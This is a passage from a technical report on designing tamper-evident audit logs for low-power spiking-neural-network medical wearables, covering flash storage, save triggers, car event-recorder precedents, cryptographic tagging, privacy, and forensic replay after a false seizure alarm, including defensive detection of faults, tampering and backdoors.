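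Drift makes the weight-change ratio meaningless, since all the weights move a little even when the chip learns nothing. A hash of the weights doesn't help either, because two readings of the same network will almost never match exactly. The log should contain approximate weight values with their measurement error, the temperature, and a reading of a reference resistor that doesn't learn. Test inputs remain useful, but the device has to run each one several times and log how often the network gives each answer. If the network detects a pattern in 19 of 20 runs in January and only 12 of 20 in June, the decline is real, even if no one can identify the weights responsible.

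## Saving and protecting the record

The example device's ring buffer keeps inputs for only 30 seconds, and a power failure erases it. The device therefore has to identify which 30-second stretches matter, copy them to flash before they are lost, and store them so that any alteration can be detected.

### Four steps from buffer to flash

Saving a window takes four steps. The device detects a trigger and records its time and cause. It keeps recording for a few seconds to capture what followed, then freezes the window so that new data can't overwrite it. It writes the window to flash, and then marks it as complete.

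Freezing doesn't require a second buffer. New inputs arrive at 1 kilobyte a second, while the flash chips that Loeck and colleagues compare could store the window's 34 kilobytes of inputs and neuron states in about 50 milliseconds, provided the sectors are blank. If the device saves the oldest data first and keeps a kilobyte of the buffer spare, new data never overwrite data that it hasn't saved yet.

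In *Efficient State Retention for Transiently-powered Embedded Sensing*, Bhatti and Mottola tested a way to mark saved data as complete on microcontrollers that run on harvested energy and often lose power. The program writes a random number and the size of the data, then the data, then the same number and size again. After a restart, it uses the copy only if both marks are present and their random numbers match. It ignores an incomplete copy, because resuming from one could cause a malfunction. An audit log should instead keep the incomplete copy and label it as such, since even half a window shows that a trigger occurred and that the power failed soon afterwards.

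They also measured a save on a board with a Cortex-M3 processor. Saving all 80 kilobytes of memory took just over 3 seconds and 85 millijoules, or about 130 nanojoules a bit. At that rate, saving one window would take 35 millijoules, not the 13.6 calculated from the assumed 50 nanojoules a bit. Writing to flash used most of the energy, so they tried comparing each block with the previous copy and rewriting only the blocks that had changed. The first save then took 94.5 millijoules, but later ones took less if few blocks had changed. Like the lists of changed weights in the last section, this method suits the checkpoints of a chip that learns slowly, but not input windows, which are always new.

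### What should trigger a save

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The device acts | false alarms, wrong commands | missed detections |
| Abnormal activity | overload, silent or runaway layers | failures with normal-looking activity |
| Sensor fault | loose electrodes, dead channels | a plausible but wrong signal |
| Human report | whatever the wearer or a clinician notices | harm that nobody notices in time |
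| Random time | a small sample of everything | most single incidents |

Saving a window for every action would use too much power. If the device sends 500 commands a day, saving a window for each one takes 6.8 joules, an average of 79 microwatts. Saving windows for only a random one in 25 commands, plus every command that someone overrides, would reduce the average to a little over 3 microwatts.

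The limit for abnormal activity is hard to set. The device produces 345,600 layer counts a day, one per second for each of four layers. If the counts vary at random, a limit of three standard deviations gives about 930 false triggers a day, and a limit of five gives one every five days. As with exception records, the limits should come from recordings of normal use. A lasting fault can also set off the same trigger repeatedly. If a loose electrode made the device save one window after another, it would use up the day's energy for windows in less than an hour. The device should limit the number of windows per cause and count the triggers it suppresses.

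People usually report problems late. If a wearer presses a button a minute after a missed detection, the buffer no longer contains it. The replay record leaves 58 kilobytes of on-chip memory free, enough for roughly another 50 seconds of inputs, but a clinician who hears about the problem the next day will have only the summaries and any saved windows.

Some failures set off none of these triggers. Suppose the device doesn't recognise the pattern when its wearer is lying down. The sensors work, the network is active, no command goes out, and the wearer blames the illness for the symptoms. Only a window saved at a random time can catch this, because its timing doesn't depend on the device detecting or the wearer noticing anything. One random window an hour covers 12 minutes a day, or 0.8% of the time. If the pattern occurs 20 times a day and the device misses half of them, a random window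 will catch a missed one about every 12 days. Random windows are therefore unlikely to explain any particular incident, but a thousand such devices would catch about 80 missed patterns a day. Someone with a better detector or a trained eye still has to check the windows, because the device will have logged each missed pattern as "no pattern".

The device could calculate the random moment in each hour from a secret key. An operator then couldn't prepare for it, and an auditor with the key could work out when each window was due and notice if one was missing.

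### Event data recorders in cars

Cars already save a short window of data when an event triggers it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have an event data recorder that meets its rules. The recorder continuously updates a buffer in volatile memory (NHTSA, 2013). It saves the buffer permanently if the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds or if a device such as an airbag deploys, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. A field at the end of the record shows whether the recorder finished writing it.

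NHTSA's rules originally required event data recorders in cars to save the last 5 seconds before a crash, with two samples a second of signals such as speed, throttle and braking. A study commissioned by NHTSA found that this was often too short, as the recordings missed the start of the driver's steering in 64% of crashes at intersections, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. In a second phase, the researchers used recordings of everyday driving to measure how far back drivers' actions began, and found that 20 seconds covered 90% of cases. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds. It also raised the rate to ten samples a second, because a recorder taking two a second can miss a quick press of the brake.

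General Motors considered eight seconds more than sufficient. The engineering association SAE objected that few of the recorders in the study had stored steering at all, and that some older ones registered only turns of more than 16 degrees. NHTSA accepted that small steering movements could matter but kept the 20 seconds. The steering percentages are therefore less certain than they look, but the study's method is still useful. A designer with recordings of real failures can measure how long before each failure its cause began, and choose a window that covers 90% of them. The example device's 30-second window is only an assumption.

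The longer window and new rate add only 1,330 bytes per crash for seven signals, but General Motors, which records 46 signals, expected its records to grow from 720 bytes to 8,260. Manufacturers also said they would need larger capacitors to finish writing after a crash had cut the power. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the change, which will now apply to a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031.

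A car's recorder can also miss a crash that badly hurts someone, because hitting a pedestrian may slow the car too little to trigger a recording. Safety groups and insurers asked NHTSA to change the threshold to include crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A wearable has the same problem if its triggers respond to what happens to the device and not to its wearer.

### Power failures

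If the battery runs down slowly, the device can stop its other work early and keep enough energy for one last save. A sudden disconnection leaves only what a capacitor holds:

usable energy = ½ × C × (starting voltage² − lowest working voltage²)

Saving a whole window would take a capacitor of about 4,700 microfarads discharging from 3 to 1.8 volts, which is bulky for a wearable. Finishing one 512-byte page takes only about 70 microfarads. The designer should therefore give each page its own header and completion mark, so that an interruption loses at most one page of the data already on its way to flash. The capacitor needs some margin because, as Loeck and colleagues note, up to 10% of flash cells can need their worst-case write time when the voltage is low, the chip is hot or the cells are worn.

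Reserve power can matter more than the length of the recording window. Ford told NHTSA that one of its 2007 models could store more than 20 seconds of data, but in an engine control unit that had no reserve power and didn't meet the crash-survival rules. Ford later switched to a recorder that kept only 5 seconds but met the rules.

The file system also has to survive the failure. In Loeck and colleagues' simulations, LittleFS was ready again 0.2 seconds after a crash. YAFFS took up to 0.4 seconds when the flash was no more than about three quarters full, and 1.6 seconds or more when it was fuller and YAFFS had started clearing out old data. YAFFS also needed at least 609 kilobytes of working memory for a 128-megabyte chip, six times what the example device has. NF2FS, a research file system, couldn't restart unless the device had shut down properly.

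### Worn and full memory

NOR flash withstands about 100,000 erases per cell. The log as a whole will never reach that number, because a 128-megabyte chip takes 12 days to fill once, even at the full allowance. But a small item rewritten in the same place, such as a restart counter or a "last page written" pointer, would wear out its sector in 69 days if it required an erase every minute. The device should instead add new pages in sequence and, after a restart, look for the complete page with the highest serial number.

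When the memory is full, the device has to overwrite something or stop recording. NHTSA requires car recorders to lock the record of a crash in which an airbag deployed, so that nothing can overwrite it. The example device could likewise lock the windows that follow a human report or a stimulator fault, and overwrite the oldest summaries first. But locked windows can also fill the memory if the trigger is faulty or someone sets it off on purpose, so they need to be limited to a fixed share of the space. The device should also record the serial numbers of the pages it overwrites. Otherwise an investigator can't distinguish routine overwriting from deletion.

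File systems may fail earlier than expected. In the same simulations, SPIFFS became more than ten times slower when nearly full, and NF2FS ran out of space and crashed even though much of the flash held only deleted files.

### Clocks and missing records

An ordinary watch crystal can be wrong by 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day and about 52 seconds a month. This error matters when an investigator compares the log with records from a hospital monitor or a phone, though it doesn't affect the order of entries within the log. Whenever the device connects to a phone, it should log both its own time and the phone's, without resetting its clock. The investigator can then correct the timestamps between connections. Resetting the clock could give two different moments the same timestamp.

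A clock that loses power can't measure how long it was off. The data required in a car's crash recorder don't include a date. Instead, the recorder counts how many times it has been switched on, and stores one count at the crash and another when someone downloads the data. If the counts are 4,112 and 4,115, the car was started three times after the crash, and an investigator might ask why. A wearable can combine a restart counter with the time since the last restart to put its entries in order even if nobody knows the date.

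Pages need serial numbers, as entries do. At about one page every five seconds, a 16-bit number would return to zero after four days, so each page needs a 32-bit number. If the device stops writing for an hour and then continues with the next number, the serial numbers will not show the gap. An auditor can detect it only because the one-a-second decision entries for that hour are missing.

### Detecting changes to the log

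Records need protection from deliberate acts as well as accidents. In comments on NHTSA's 2026 rule, a group at IEEE, an engineering association, warned that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to delete or copy crash data. The operator of a medical device might also have a motive to delete or copy its data.

Suppose the example device closes one record a minute, and in minute 500 an intruder gets full access and wants to change the record from minute 300.

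A hash chain includes the previous record's hash in each new one:

hash 300 = H(hash 299, record 300)

Changing record 300 changes every hash after it, but the intruder can recalculate them all, since anyone can calculate a hash. The change can be detected only if someone outside the device has kept a hash from after minute 300, such as one the device sent to a phone.

A message authentication code prevents this by adding a secret key. It is a short tag that only someone with the key can calculate:

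tag 300 = MAC(key, tag 299, record 300)

An intruder can't produce a valid tag without the key. However, the device needs the key to make new tags, so an intruder with full access can read the key from memory and forge every tag from the first onward.

The remedy is to replace the key after each record and erase the old one:

key 301 = H(key 300)

Each minute, the device replaces its key with a hash of that key, so an intruder who breaks in at minute 500 finds only key 500. A hash works in one direction, so the intruder can't recover key 300 and use it to alter record 300 undetected. The auditor keeps a copy of the first key and can calculate all the others. The intruder can still forge records from minute 500 onwards, or delete the latest ones and claim that the device broke down at minute 299. Sending a tag to a phone every hour would expose the deletion of any record older than the last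 tag sent.

Anyone who has the first key can forge the entire log. If the maker might be under investigation, an independent body should install that key and keep the only copy.

LittleFS saves a changed file in a new place, so the old key would stay in flash until the file system happened to erase that sector. The device should therefore store keys outside the file system. Many flash chips can change ones to zeros without an erase, so the device can write zeros over each old key. A 4-kilobyte sector holds 256 keys of 128 bits. With a new key every minute, the sector would need an erase about every four hours and would last 49 years.

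### What one tag a minute costs

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has published a standard based on the Ascon family of algorithms for devices too small for conventional cryptography, including medical implants. The four algorithms in it are Ascon-AEAD128, which encrypts data and produces an authentication tag; Ascon-Hash256; and two hash functions with adjustable output length. There is no dedicated message authentication code yet, although NIST is considering one. Ascon-AEAD128 can serve as one because it can also authenticate data without encrypting them. It needs a number that never repeats under the same key, and the minute's number is suitable. The device should switch to a new key after a restart so that it can't use the same key and number together twice.

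Ascon mixes 320 bits of internal state in repeated rounds, using only simple logic operations and rotations. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure computing in memory, describes a version called Ascon-128a, which takes in 128 bits at a time and runs eight rounds for each block. Ascon-AEAD128 uses the same numbers. Both also run 12 rounds at the start and 12 at the end, however short the message is. A 32-bit entry with its own tag therefore takes 0.75 rounds per bit, while a minute of log under one tag, 60,000 bits at the full allowance, takes 0.063, about a twelfth as much. Each tag is 128 bits long, so tagging every entry would also make the stored log several times larger.

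*A Comprehensive Survey on the Implementations, Attacks, and Countermeasures* (2023) reports a measured 0.86 nanojoules per bit for an earlier version of Ascon on a reconfigurable chip. The chip used 33.5 milliwatts, including about 27 milliwatts of static power, which it draws even when idle. Left on, it would use 540 times the example device's allowance. The energy per bit is therefore realistic only for a chip that turns off completely between tags, or for a purpose-built circuit, which should use less.

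Ascon can also run in software on an ordinary processor. Bhatti and Mottola's Cortex-M3 drew up to 0.365 milliamperes per megahertz, or about 1.2 nanojoules per clock cycle at 3.3 volts. Assuming Ascon takes 100 cycles per byte, it would use about 15 nanojoules per bit.

| | Circuit | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Processing one minute of log | 52 µJ | 900 µJ |
| Saving the tag | 6 µJ | 6 µJ |
| Average power | 1 µW | 15 µW |

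A circuit would use 2% of the allowance, and software would use 30%. A newer processor could use far less than this one. Results vary between processors, which is why *Review of the NIST Light-weight Cryptography Finalists* (Buchanan and Maglaras, 2023) compared the energy use of Ascon and the other nine finalists on four Arduino boards. A designer should measure the software on the processor that will run it.

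The same arithmetic rules out hashing the full spike stream, one of the summaries from the section on shrinking the spike record. The hash would have to process 10,000 ten-bit addresses a second, which at 0.86 nanojoules a bit takes 86 microwatts, more than the whole allowance. Hashing with Ascon also takes more rounds per bit than encryption does. Unless the chip has a much more efficient hash circuit, an investigator will have to check a replay against the layer and neuron counts instead.

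### False data and a log that was off

A valid tag shows only that a record hasn't changed since the device made it. If someone connected the electrodes to a signal generator, the log would accurately record the false signal. Someone could also replace the firmware with a program that generates false data and tags it correctly.

*SensorGuard-RV* (2026) applies protection earlier, using an Ascon circuit to protect each reading on its way from the sensor to the processor. At 100 megahertz, its two practical versions need 15 or 27 clock cycles for a four-byte reading. The circuit would expose changes made on the wire between the sensor and the processor, but a false signal that enters through the electrode would still get a valid tag. Comparing several channels, or comparing the input with the measured effect of a stimulation, is more likely to reveal such a signal.

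Cryptography can't recover events that happened while the log was off. The gap will be visible, but a flat battery and a deliberate shutdown may look the same. The device can make a deliberate shutdown harder to disguise by logging its battery voltage every minute, every change to the log's settings, and the cause of each restart. If the battery was at 80% a minute before the gap, it probably didn't run flat.

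### Privacy

The log of a body-worn device is a medical record, even if its maker thinks of it as engineering data. Input windows contain the wearer's nerve or heart signals, and action entries show when symptoms occurred. Layer counts may reveal when the wearer slept or exercised, and learned weights may reflect their habits. Random windows are the most intrusive because they record moments when nothing went wrong.

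The rules for car recorders avoid part of the problem by excluding sound and video from event data. A keyword spotter's log can't exclude sound if an investigator is to replay the inputs, so its recorded windows would include other people's speech, encoded as events. Kashif and colleagues note that consent becomes unclear when a device learns continuously from its surroundings. The same problem applies to a log that stores the data the device learned from.

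Encryption adds almost no overhead here, since Ascon-AEAD128 encrypts and tags the data in the same pass without making them longer. The designer should encrypt the inputs with one key and everything else with another. An investigator could then read the actions and counts first, and ask for the key to the inputs only if those are not enough. When the storage period ends, the device can delete a window's data but keep its tag. Later tags depend on the deleted window only through that tag, so the rest of the log can still be verified.

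### The example device's log

The regular decision entries can shrink from 64 bits to 32 if the device stores the serial number and full time once per page. At that size, the entries, layer counts, neuron counts and a daily checkpoint together take 305 bits a second, leaving 695. That would be enough for 250 windows a day if each window held only its 240,000 bits of inputs.

The real number is much lower because a window also needs a copy of the neuron states, which brings it to 272,000 bits. The input counts, dropped-event counts and pair counters take another 160 bits a second. Each 512-byte page needs a header of perhaps 128 bits, and replacing the key every minute takes two small writes to flash. Some parts also draw power constantly. The table's assumed values are 5 microwatts for the buffer memory, 3 for the counting circuits, 1 for the clock, and 1 for the idle flash chip and the capacitor.

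| Item | Bits a second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 32 | 1.6 µW |
| Layer counts | 64 | 3.2 µW |
| Neuron counts | 200 | 10.0 µW |
| Daily checkpoint | 9 | 0.5 µW |
| Input counts, dropped events and pair counters | 160 | 8.0 µW |
| Page headers, encryption, tags and new keys | about 25 | 2.8 µW |
| Parts that are always on (assumed) | – | 10.0 µW |
| Left for windows | about 280 | 13.9 µW |

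The remaining 13.9 microwatts are enough for 88 windows a day, about a third of the first estimate. Twenty-four could be chosen at random and 20 could follow commands, which leaves 44 for abnormal activity, sensor faults and human reports. Encrypting in software, at 15 nanojoules a bit, would reduce the total to about 37 windows a day.

The energy needed to store a bit matters more than any other assumption. At the 130 nanojoules per bit that Bhatti and Mottola's board needed, the summaries and the checkpoint alone would take 60 microwatts, which exceeds the allowance even if the device saves no windows. If the finished device needs that much, the obvious way to save energy is to store the neuron counts less often. Even at 50 nanojoules per bit, storing them every two minutes instead of every minute would free enough energy to save another 32 windows a day, but a dead neuron would take a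 minute longer to show up.

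## Reading the log after an incident

Suppose the example device detects epileptic seizures. At 03:12 one night, while its wearer was asleep in hospital, it commanded stimulation, but a separate recording of her brain activity shows no seizure. An investigator with the device and its log has five plausible explanations to consider: a faulty sensor, an unfamiliar but genuine input, a change caused by learning, a failed neuron or memory cell, and an altered network.

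How far the investigator gets depends on which of these logs the designer chose:

| Log | Contents |
|---|---|
| Actions only | decisions with their scores, commands, measured current, interventions |
| Actions with counts | the same, plus events per input channel, spikes per layer and dropped events each second, and spikes per neuron each minute |
| Full log | the same, plus the 30 seconds of inputs around the command, the neuron states and a checkpoint of the weights |

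A few more assumptions keep the case simple. The chip is digital and works in timesteps, and its maker has published an emulator that matches it exactly. The chip learns only while charging. That evening it finished learning at 21:00, saved a checkpoint, and then kept its weights fixed. It sends fewer than 20 commands a day, so its energy budget is enough to save a window after each one.

### What the device did

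The action record is the place to start because it separates what the network signalled from what the stimulator did. In the entry for 03:12:07, the network signalled a seizure, with a score of 52 for "seizure" and 31 for "no seizure". A command followed, and the sensor measured a normal current, so the stimulator carried out the command. Nobody intervened, and the "seizure" score stayed below 15 for the rest of the night.

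When a controller can adjust the stimulation settings, the log should store each command and the resulting settings, not just the word "stimulate". The brain-stimulation controller that Nguyen and colleagues trained can lower, keep or raise the frequency, pulse width and current, up to fixed limits of 180 hertz, 400 microseconds and 250 microamperes. A "raise" command changes nothing if the setting is already at its limit. An investigator who had only the commands would have to work through every one since the last known settings, and a single missing entry could make the result wrong.

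A normal current reading shows that a pulse passed through the electrode, but some of the current may have bypassed the tissue through fluid between two contacts.

### Three replays

With the full log, the investigator can replay the recorded inputs through three versions of the network: the emulator with the approved weights, the emulator with the 21:00 weights, and the recovered chip with whatever weights it still holds. The table shows which versions repeat the false alarm.

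| Cause | Approved weights | 21:00 weights | Recovered chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Unfamiliar but genuine input | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Hidden behavior in the approved network | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Change through learning | – | alarm | alarm |
| Weights altered before 21:00 | – | alarm | alarm |
| Memory cell failed before 21:00 | – | alarm | alarm |
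| Weights altered after 21:00 | – | – | alarm |
| Permanent hardware fault after 21:00 | – | – | alarm |
| Temporary hardware fault | – | – | – |

The replays sort the causes into groups but can't separate those within a group. They can also mislead when two causes combine. If learning made the network oversensitive to a loose electrode, replaying the input with the approved weights would not reproduce the alarm, and the investigator might blame learning alone. An incomplete input record could produce the last row's result without any hardware fault.

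The recovered chip is easy to spoil as evidence. A flat battery can erase its weights, and a restart then loads a fresh copy from flash. The investigator should therefore keep the device powered, turn learning off, and copy the weights before running any test.

### A faulty sensor

The strongest sign of a faulty sensor is one channel that behaves unlike the rest. Suppose the counts show that channel 6 rose from its usual 50 events a second to 240 just before the command, while the other 15 channels stayed near 50. The input window also records when each event occurred, and a burst in step with the mains supply would suggest that a loose electrode was picking up electrical interference.

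To find out whether channel 6 mattered, the investigator can replace its events with ordinary ones from a randomly saved window and run the replay again. If the alarm still occurs, channel 6 was not needed to produce it. Normal counts on every channel would rule out a dead or runaway channel, but not a channel sending a wrong signal that looks plausible.

A loose contact, a twitching muscle under that electrode, or a false signal fed in by someone could all leave the same trace. The device measures every channel against a shared reference electrode, so if the reference came loose, all 16 channels would change together, as they would if something had happened in the wearer's body. An electrode's resistance to a small test current, measured before anyone moves the electrode, is better evidence of a loose contact than anything in the event record.

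### An unfamiliar but genuine input

The wearer may have been chewing in her sleep or taking a new drug that changed her brain rhythms. Several channels would then change together in a way a body can produce, and all three replays would repeat the alarm. If the replay with the approved weights doesn't repeat it, the input alone can't explain the alarm.

Higher spike counts are as consistent with a change in what the chip is monitoring as with a chip fault. *Neuromorphic Parameter Estimation for Power Converter Health Monitoring Using Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a spiking network that monitors electrical equipment. When the equipment failed suddenly, the network's spike rate jumped from 6.3% to 11.8% in the same cycle. When the equipment wore out slowly, the rate rose from 6.6% to 10.9%. The network was working correctly both times, and the extra spikes came from the change in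 the equipment.

Calling an input "unfamiliar" is also a claim about the training data, which are not in the log. The investigator has to ask the maker for them and check whether they include anything similar. If they do, the device made an ordinary mistake on a familiar kind of input. Even a detector that wrongly signals a seizure only once in a million decisions does so about every 12 days if it makes one decision a second.

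A loose reference electrode and hidden behavior in the approved network would produce the same replay results as an unfamiliar input.

### A change through learning

If the alarm recurs with the 21:00 weights but not with the approved weights, the network changed between approval and that evening. Learning is the most likely cause if thousands of weights moved by small amounts and the scores on the stored test signals drifted over the same period. If the alarm recurs with the approved weights, the mistake could have happened without any learning.

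The investigator can replay the 03:12 inputs through the network saved in each earlier night's checkpoint and track the "seizure" score. A rise from 20 to 52 over two months suggests gradual learning, while the same rise in one night suggests tampering, a failed memory cell or a single bad training example. If the score jumped only once, about eight replays are enough to find the jump among 180 daily checkpoints, because each replay halves the range left to search.

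A failed memory cell also changes a weight, but usually in a recognisable way. If one bit of an 8-bit weight flips, the value changes by a power of two. A weight of 5 is 00000101 in binary, so a flip in the second bit from the left makes it 69, and a flip in the leftmost bit, which holds the sign, makes it −123. A learning rule that works in small steps would rarely produce such a jump in one night. A flip in the last bit changes the weight by only 1 and looks exactly like learning. (The weight-change ratio can't separate these cases.)

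Learning can also hide damage. In a thesis on radiation effects in neuromorphic hardware, Nijsink found that learning did little to preserve the system's initial accuracy but greatly delayed its complete failure. A chip that compensates for failing cells this way would also adjust its healthy weights, so the log would show widespread learning even though the original cause was a hardware fault.

### A failed neuron or memory cell

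In *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks*, Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues simulated faults in two networks, one that recognised handwritten digits and one that recognised gestures. They made single neurons dead (never firing), saturated (firing at every step) or wrongly timed, and measured the loss of accuracy. Dead and mistimed neurons reduced accuracy only when they were in the output layer or the layer before it. Saturated neurons could reduce it in any layer. A saturated output neuron made the network choose that neuron's class every time.

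The action record alone rules out one version of the explanation, a saturated "seizure" neuron. Such a neuron would fire 1,000 times a second and push the 8-bit score to its maximum of 255, but the score at 03:12 was 52. It would also have kept signalling a seizure all night.

A neuron in an earlier layer could still be saturated. It would add about 990 spikes a second to its layer's count, about 20 times the normal variation, and its own count for the minute would reach the maximum. *RescueSNN* (2023) simulates permanent faults in the neuron circuit, where a faulty reset makes a neuron spike continuously and a faulty spike generator stops it from spiking. A wrong threshold or a large wrong weight could also cause continuous spiking, so the symptom alone doesn't show that the neuron's circuit has failed.

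The full log allows a stricter check, in which the investigator compares the four layer counts per second from the replay with the 21:00 weights against the logged counts. If all the counts and the decision scores match, a hardware fault is very unlikely. If layer 2 starts to differ at 03:11:58, the fault probably began in that layer at that time. The neuron counts are less useful because each covers a full minute and the window covers only half a minute.

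If a weight on the recovered chip differs from the checkpoint, the investigator can write the correct value back and read the cell again. A permanently stuck cell returns to the wrong value. If the cell keeps the correct value, the earlier difference may have come from a temporary flip, for example from a cosmic ray, or someone may have changed the weight.

A fault found after an incident may not have caused it. Spyrou's team also trained their networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. In these networks, the death of any single hidden-layer neuron made no difference. The digit network lost no accuracy even with 40% of its last hidden layer dead. An investigator who finds a dead neuron in such a network should replay the inputs with and without the fault before blaming it for the alarm.

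### How well spike activity reveals hardware faults

A designer can build fault detection into the device instead of leaving it to the investigator. Spyrou and colleagues propose giving each neuron a 3-bit counter that counts its output spikes and resets when an input spike arrives. A healthy neuron needs several inputs to fire once, so eight output spikes without any input indicate saturation. The counters and their warning bits would take only 4,000 bits in the example device.

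This works less well for neurons with many inputs. A neuron in the example device has 100 inputs on average, which together deliver about one spike per millisecond. If the spikes arrive at random, a gap long enough for the counter to overflow occurs about every five seconds. With 300 inputs, it would occur about once a year. A plain count per minute would detect the same saturated neuron much sooner.

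Detecting subtler faults requires predicting what each neuron should do. In *Online Performance Monitoring of Neuromorphic Computing Systems*, Mishra, Das and Kandasamy measure the spike rate and the average time between spikes at every input of a synapse array. A trained model uses these measurements to predict the average time between spikes at each output, and the monitor reports a fault when the measured value differs too much from the prediction. They simulate synapses stuck at zero, which cause missing or late spikes, and synapses at three times their proper strength, which cause extra spikes. The table gives the share of faulty one-second recordings that the monitor caught.

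| Size of synapse array | Missing spikes, 10% of inputs in use | Missing spikes, 50% in use | Extra spikes, 10% in use | Extra spikes, 50% in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 92% | 72% | 94% | 84% |
| 64 × 64 | 89% | 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 128 × 128 | 71% | 16% | 83% | 30% |

Detection gets worse as more inputs are in use because each synapse then has less influence on the output. A neuron in the example device has 100 inputs, so it is closest to the bottom row at 50% use, where the monitor missed most faults. Mishra and colleagues don't report how often it flagged healthy neurons. The models for the largest array take up 19 to 197 megabytes, far more than the device's 100 kilobytes of buffer memory.

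In *Hierarchical Model-Based Approach for ConcurrentTesting of Neuromorphic Architecture*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) later made such comparisons for both the whole system and individual neurons on an open-source processor design. They report high fault coverage with less computation. An investigator with an exact emulator doesn't need a trained model, since the emulator predicts every spike.

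Spike counts can also give an immediate warning without showing its cause. *On-Line Testing of Neuromorphic Hardware* adds two small classifiers to a spiking network on a reconfigurable chip. The classifiers use spike counts to judge whether the network's answer is likely to be right. Stratigopoulos, in *Reliability of Spiking Neural Network VLSI Implementations*, explains that they sort each run into "no fault or typical", "fault or outlier" and "low confidence", and that the chip repeats low-confidence runs. Hardware faults and unusual inputs therefore share a category, which is acceptable for a warning, but an investigator needs to tell them apart.

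Timing evidence from analog chips needs similar care. Stratigopoulos describes circuit simulations in which 31 defects stopped a neuron from working properly and another 15 changed the timing of its spikes. Ordinary manufacturing variation also changed the timing, so a neuron's odd timing may have been present since the chip was made.

Test inputs give the best evidence of a permanent fault that affects decisions. In *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits*, El-Sayed, Spyrou and colleagues (2023) found that about ten samples detected nearly all faults that reduced accuracy, both in simulation and on neuromorphic hardware. They chose samples on which the network was least certain. If the top class has four output spikes and the runner-up has two, a small fault is likely to change the answer. Stratigopoulos presents results in which six samples caught every fault that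 reduced accuracy on one accelerator.

*SpikeFI* (2024), which describes a program for simulating faults, suggests replaying compact test sets during idle time or at regular intervals. The example device could use the same signals for its tests after learning, provided its maker chose some with narrow margins. Passing a test after the incident wouldn't rule out a temporary fault at 03:12 or a permanent one that affects only unusual inputs.

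### An altered network

Someone could have changed the weights, a threshold or the firmware. Learning was off, so it can't explain any difference between the chip's weights and the 21:00 checkpoint. If every connection leading to the "seizure" neurons has changed and there was an unexplained restart, that would suggest tampering. If the weights match the checkpoint, they weren't changed later, but the firmware may have been, and altered firmware could also write false log entries with valid tags.

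The network might also have been compromised before its approval. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever a hidden signal, called a trigger, appears in the input. Otherwise, the network behaves normally. The recorded hash still matches the approved one because the network was already compromised when it was approved.

Ordinary activity statistics are unlikely to reveal a backdoor in advance, and months of spike counts from a compromised network could look entirely normal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, compared the output neurons of clean and compromised gesture-recognition networks on normal inputs. Firing rates did not differ notably. The average membrane potential for the attacker's chosen class was clearly higher in the compromised networks,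 but not by enough to cause extra spikes.

One method for detecting backdoors in spiking networks uses membrane potentials. For each class, it searches for an artificial input that raises that class's potential as far as possible above all the others. It reports a backdoor if one class can get much further ahead than the rest. It caught 90% to 100% of compromised networks in each of nine combinations of attack and dataset, while a similar existing method that used firing rates caught between 0% and 80%.

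An investigator could rarely rely on this method alone. It wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean networks, so if one suspect network in a hundred contained a backdoor, only about 7% of the flagged ones would. It also compares each class with several others, and the networks it was tested on had at least ten classes, so it wouldn't work on a detector with only "seizure" and "no seizure". It has to run on the network itself, so the investigator needs the weights and not just a log. *T-Backdoor* (2026) reports that this method and two others failed against a newer attack in several scenarios.

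The log is more useful at the moment a trigger appears. Li and colleagues point out that a trigger is a small part of the input with a disproportionate effect. An investigator could remove small groups of events from the 03:12 window and check whether removing just a few changes a clear "seizure" score to a clear "no seizure". This would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because an honestly trained network can also depend too much on a small detail. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on a log from a milliwatt device.

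### What the three logs can settle

| Explanation | Actions only | Actions with counts | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | open | likely if one channel is abnormal | shows whether that channel caused the alarm, but not why it was abnormal |
| Unfamiliar input | open | open, even if all counts rise | supported if all replays repeat the alarm and the electrodes prove sound |
| Change through learning | a gradual rise in scores is a hint | the same, with changes in neuron counts | identified in most cases by comparing checkpoints |
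| Failed neuron or memory cell | excludes a saturated "seizure" neuron | shows saturated and dead neurons | shows when the chip and the emulator diverged |
| Altered network | open | open | shows changed weights, but a backdoor may look like an unfamiliar input |

The actions-only log shows only that the network signalled a seizure, which may be enough to decide whether the stimulator's maker or the detector's maker should investigate further. Counts help most with faults that are severe and local. If channel 6 and all the layers look normal, counts barely help the investigator. Only the full log lets anyone test an explanation by changing something and rerunning the network.

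### Reconstruction and explanation

Replay reconstructs what happened, down to every spike and membrane potential. To explain the alarm, an investigator still has to find out which of those details mattered.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how large the gap can be between recording a chip's activity and understanding the chip. They ran three video games on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. They could record every transistor without error, and engineers already knew exactly how the chip worked. They then tested whether standard neuroscience methods, applied to the recordings, would lead to the same understanding.

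The methods found many patterns. The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time and found some that stopped only one game when disabled. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these transistors were responsible for that game, but they performed simple operations such as addition, which that game happened to need in a way the others did not. None of the analyses revealed how the processor was organised.

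Kashif and colleagues suggest that auditors study a spiking network as a dynamical system, examining its rhythms, how closely its neurons synchronise, and which patterns its activity settles into. This could show that a network was close to runaway activity. But Jonas and Kording also studied rhythms and shared patterns of activity in their processor, and didn't find out what its parts were for.

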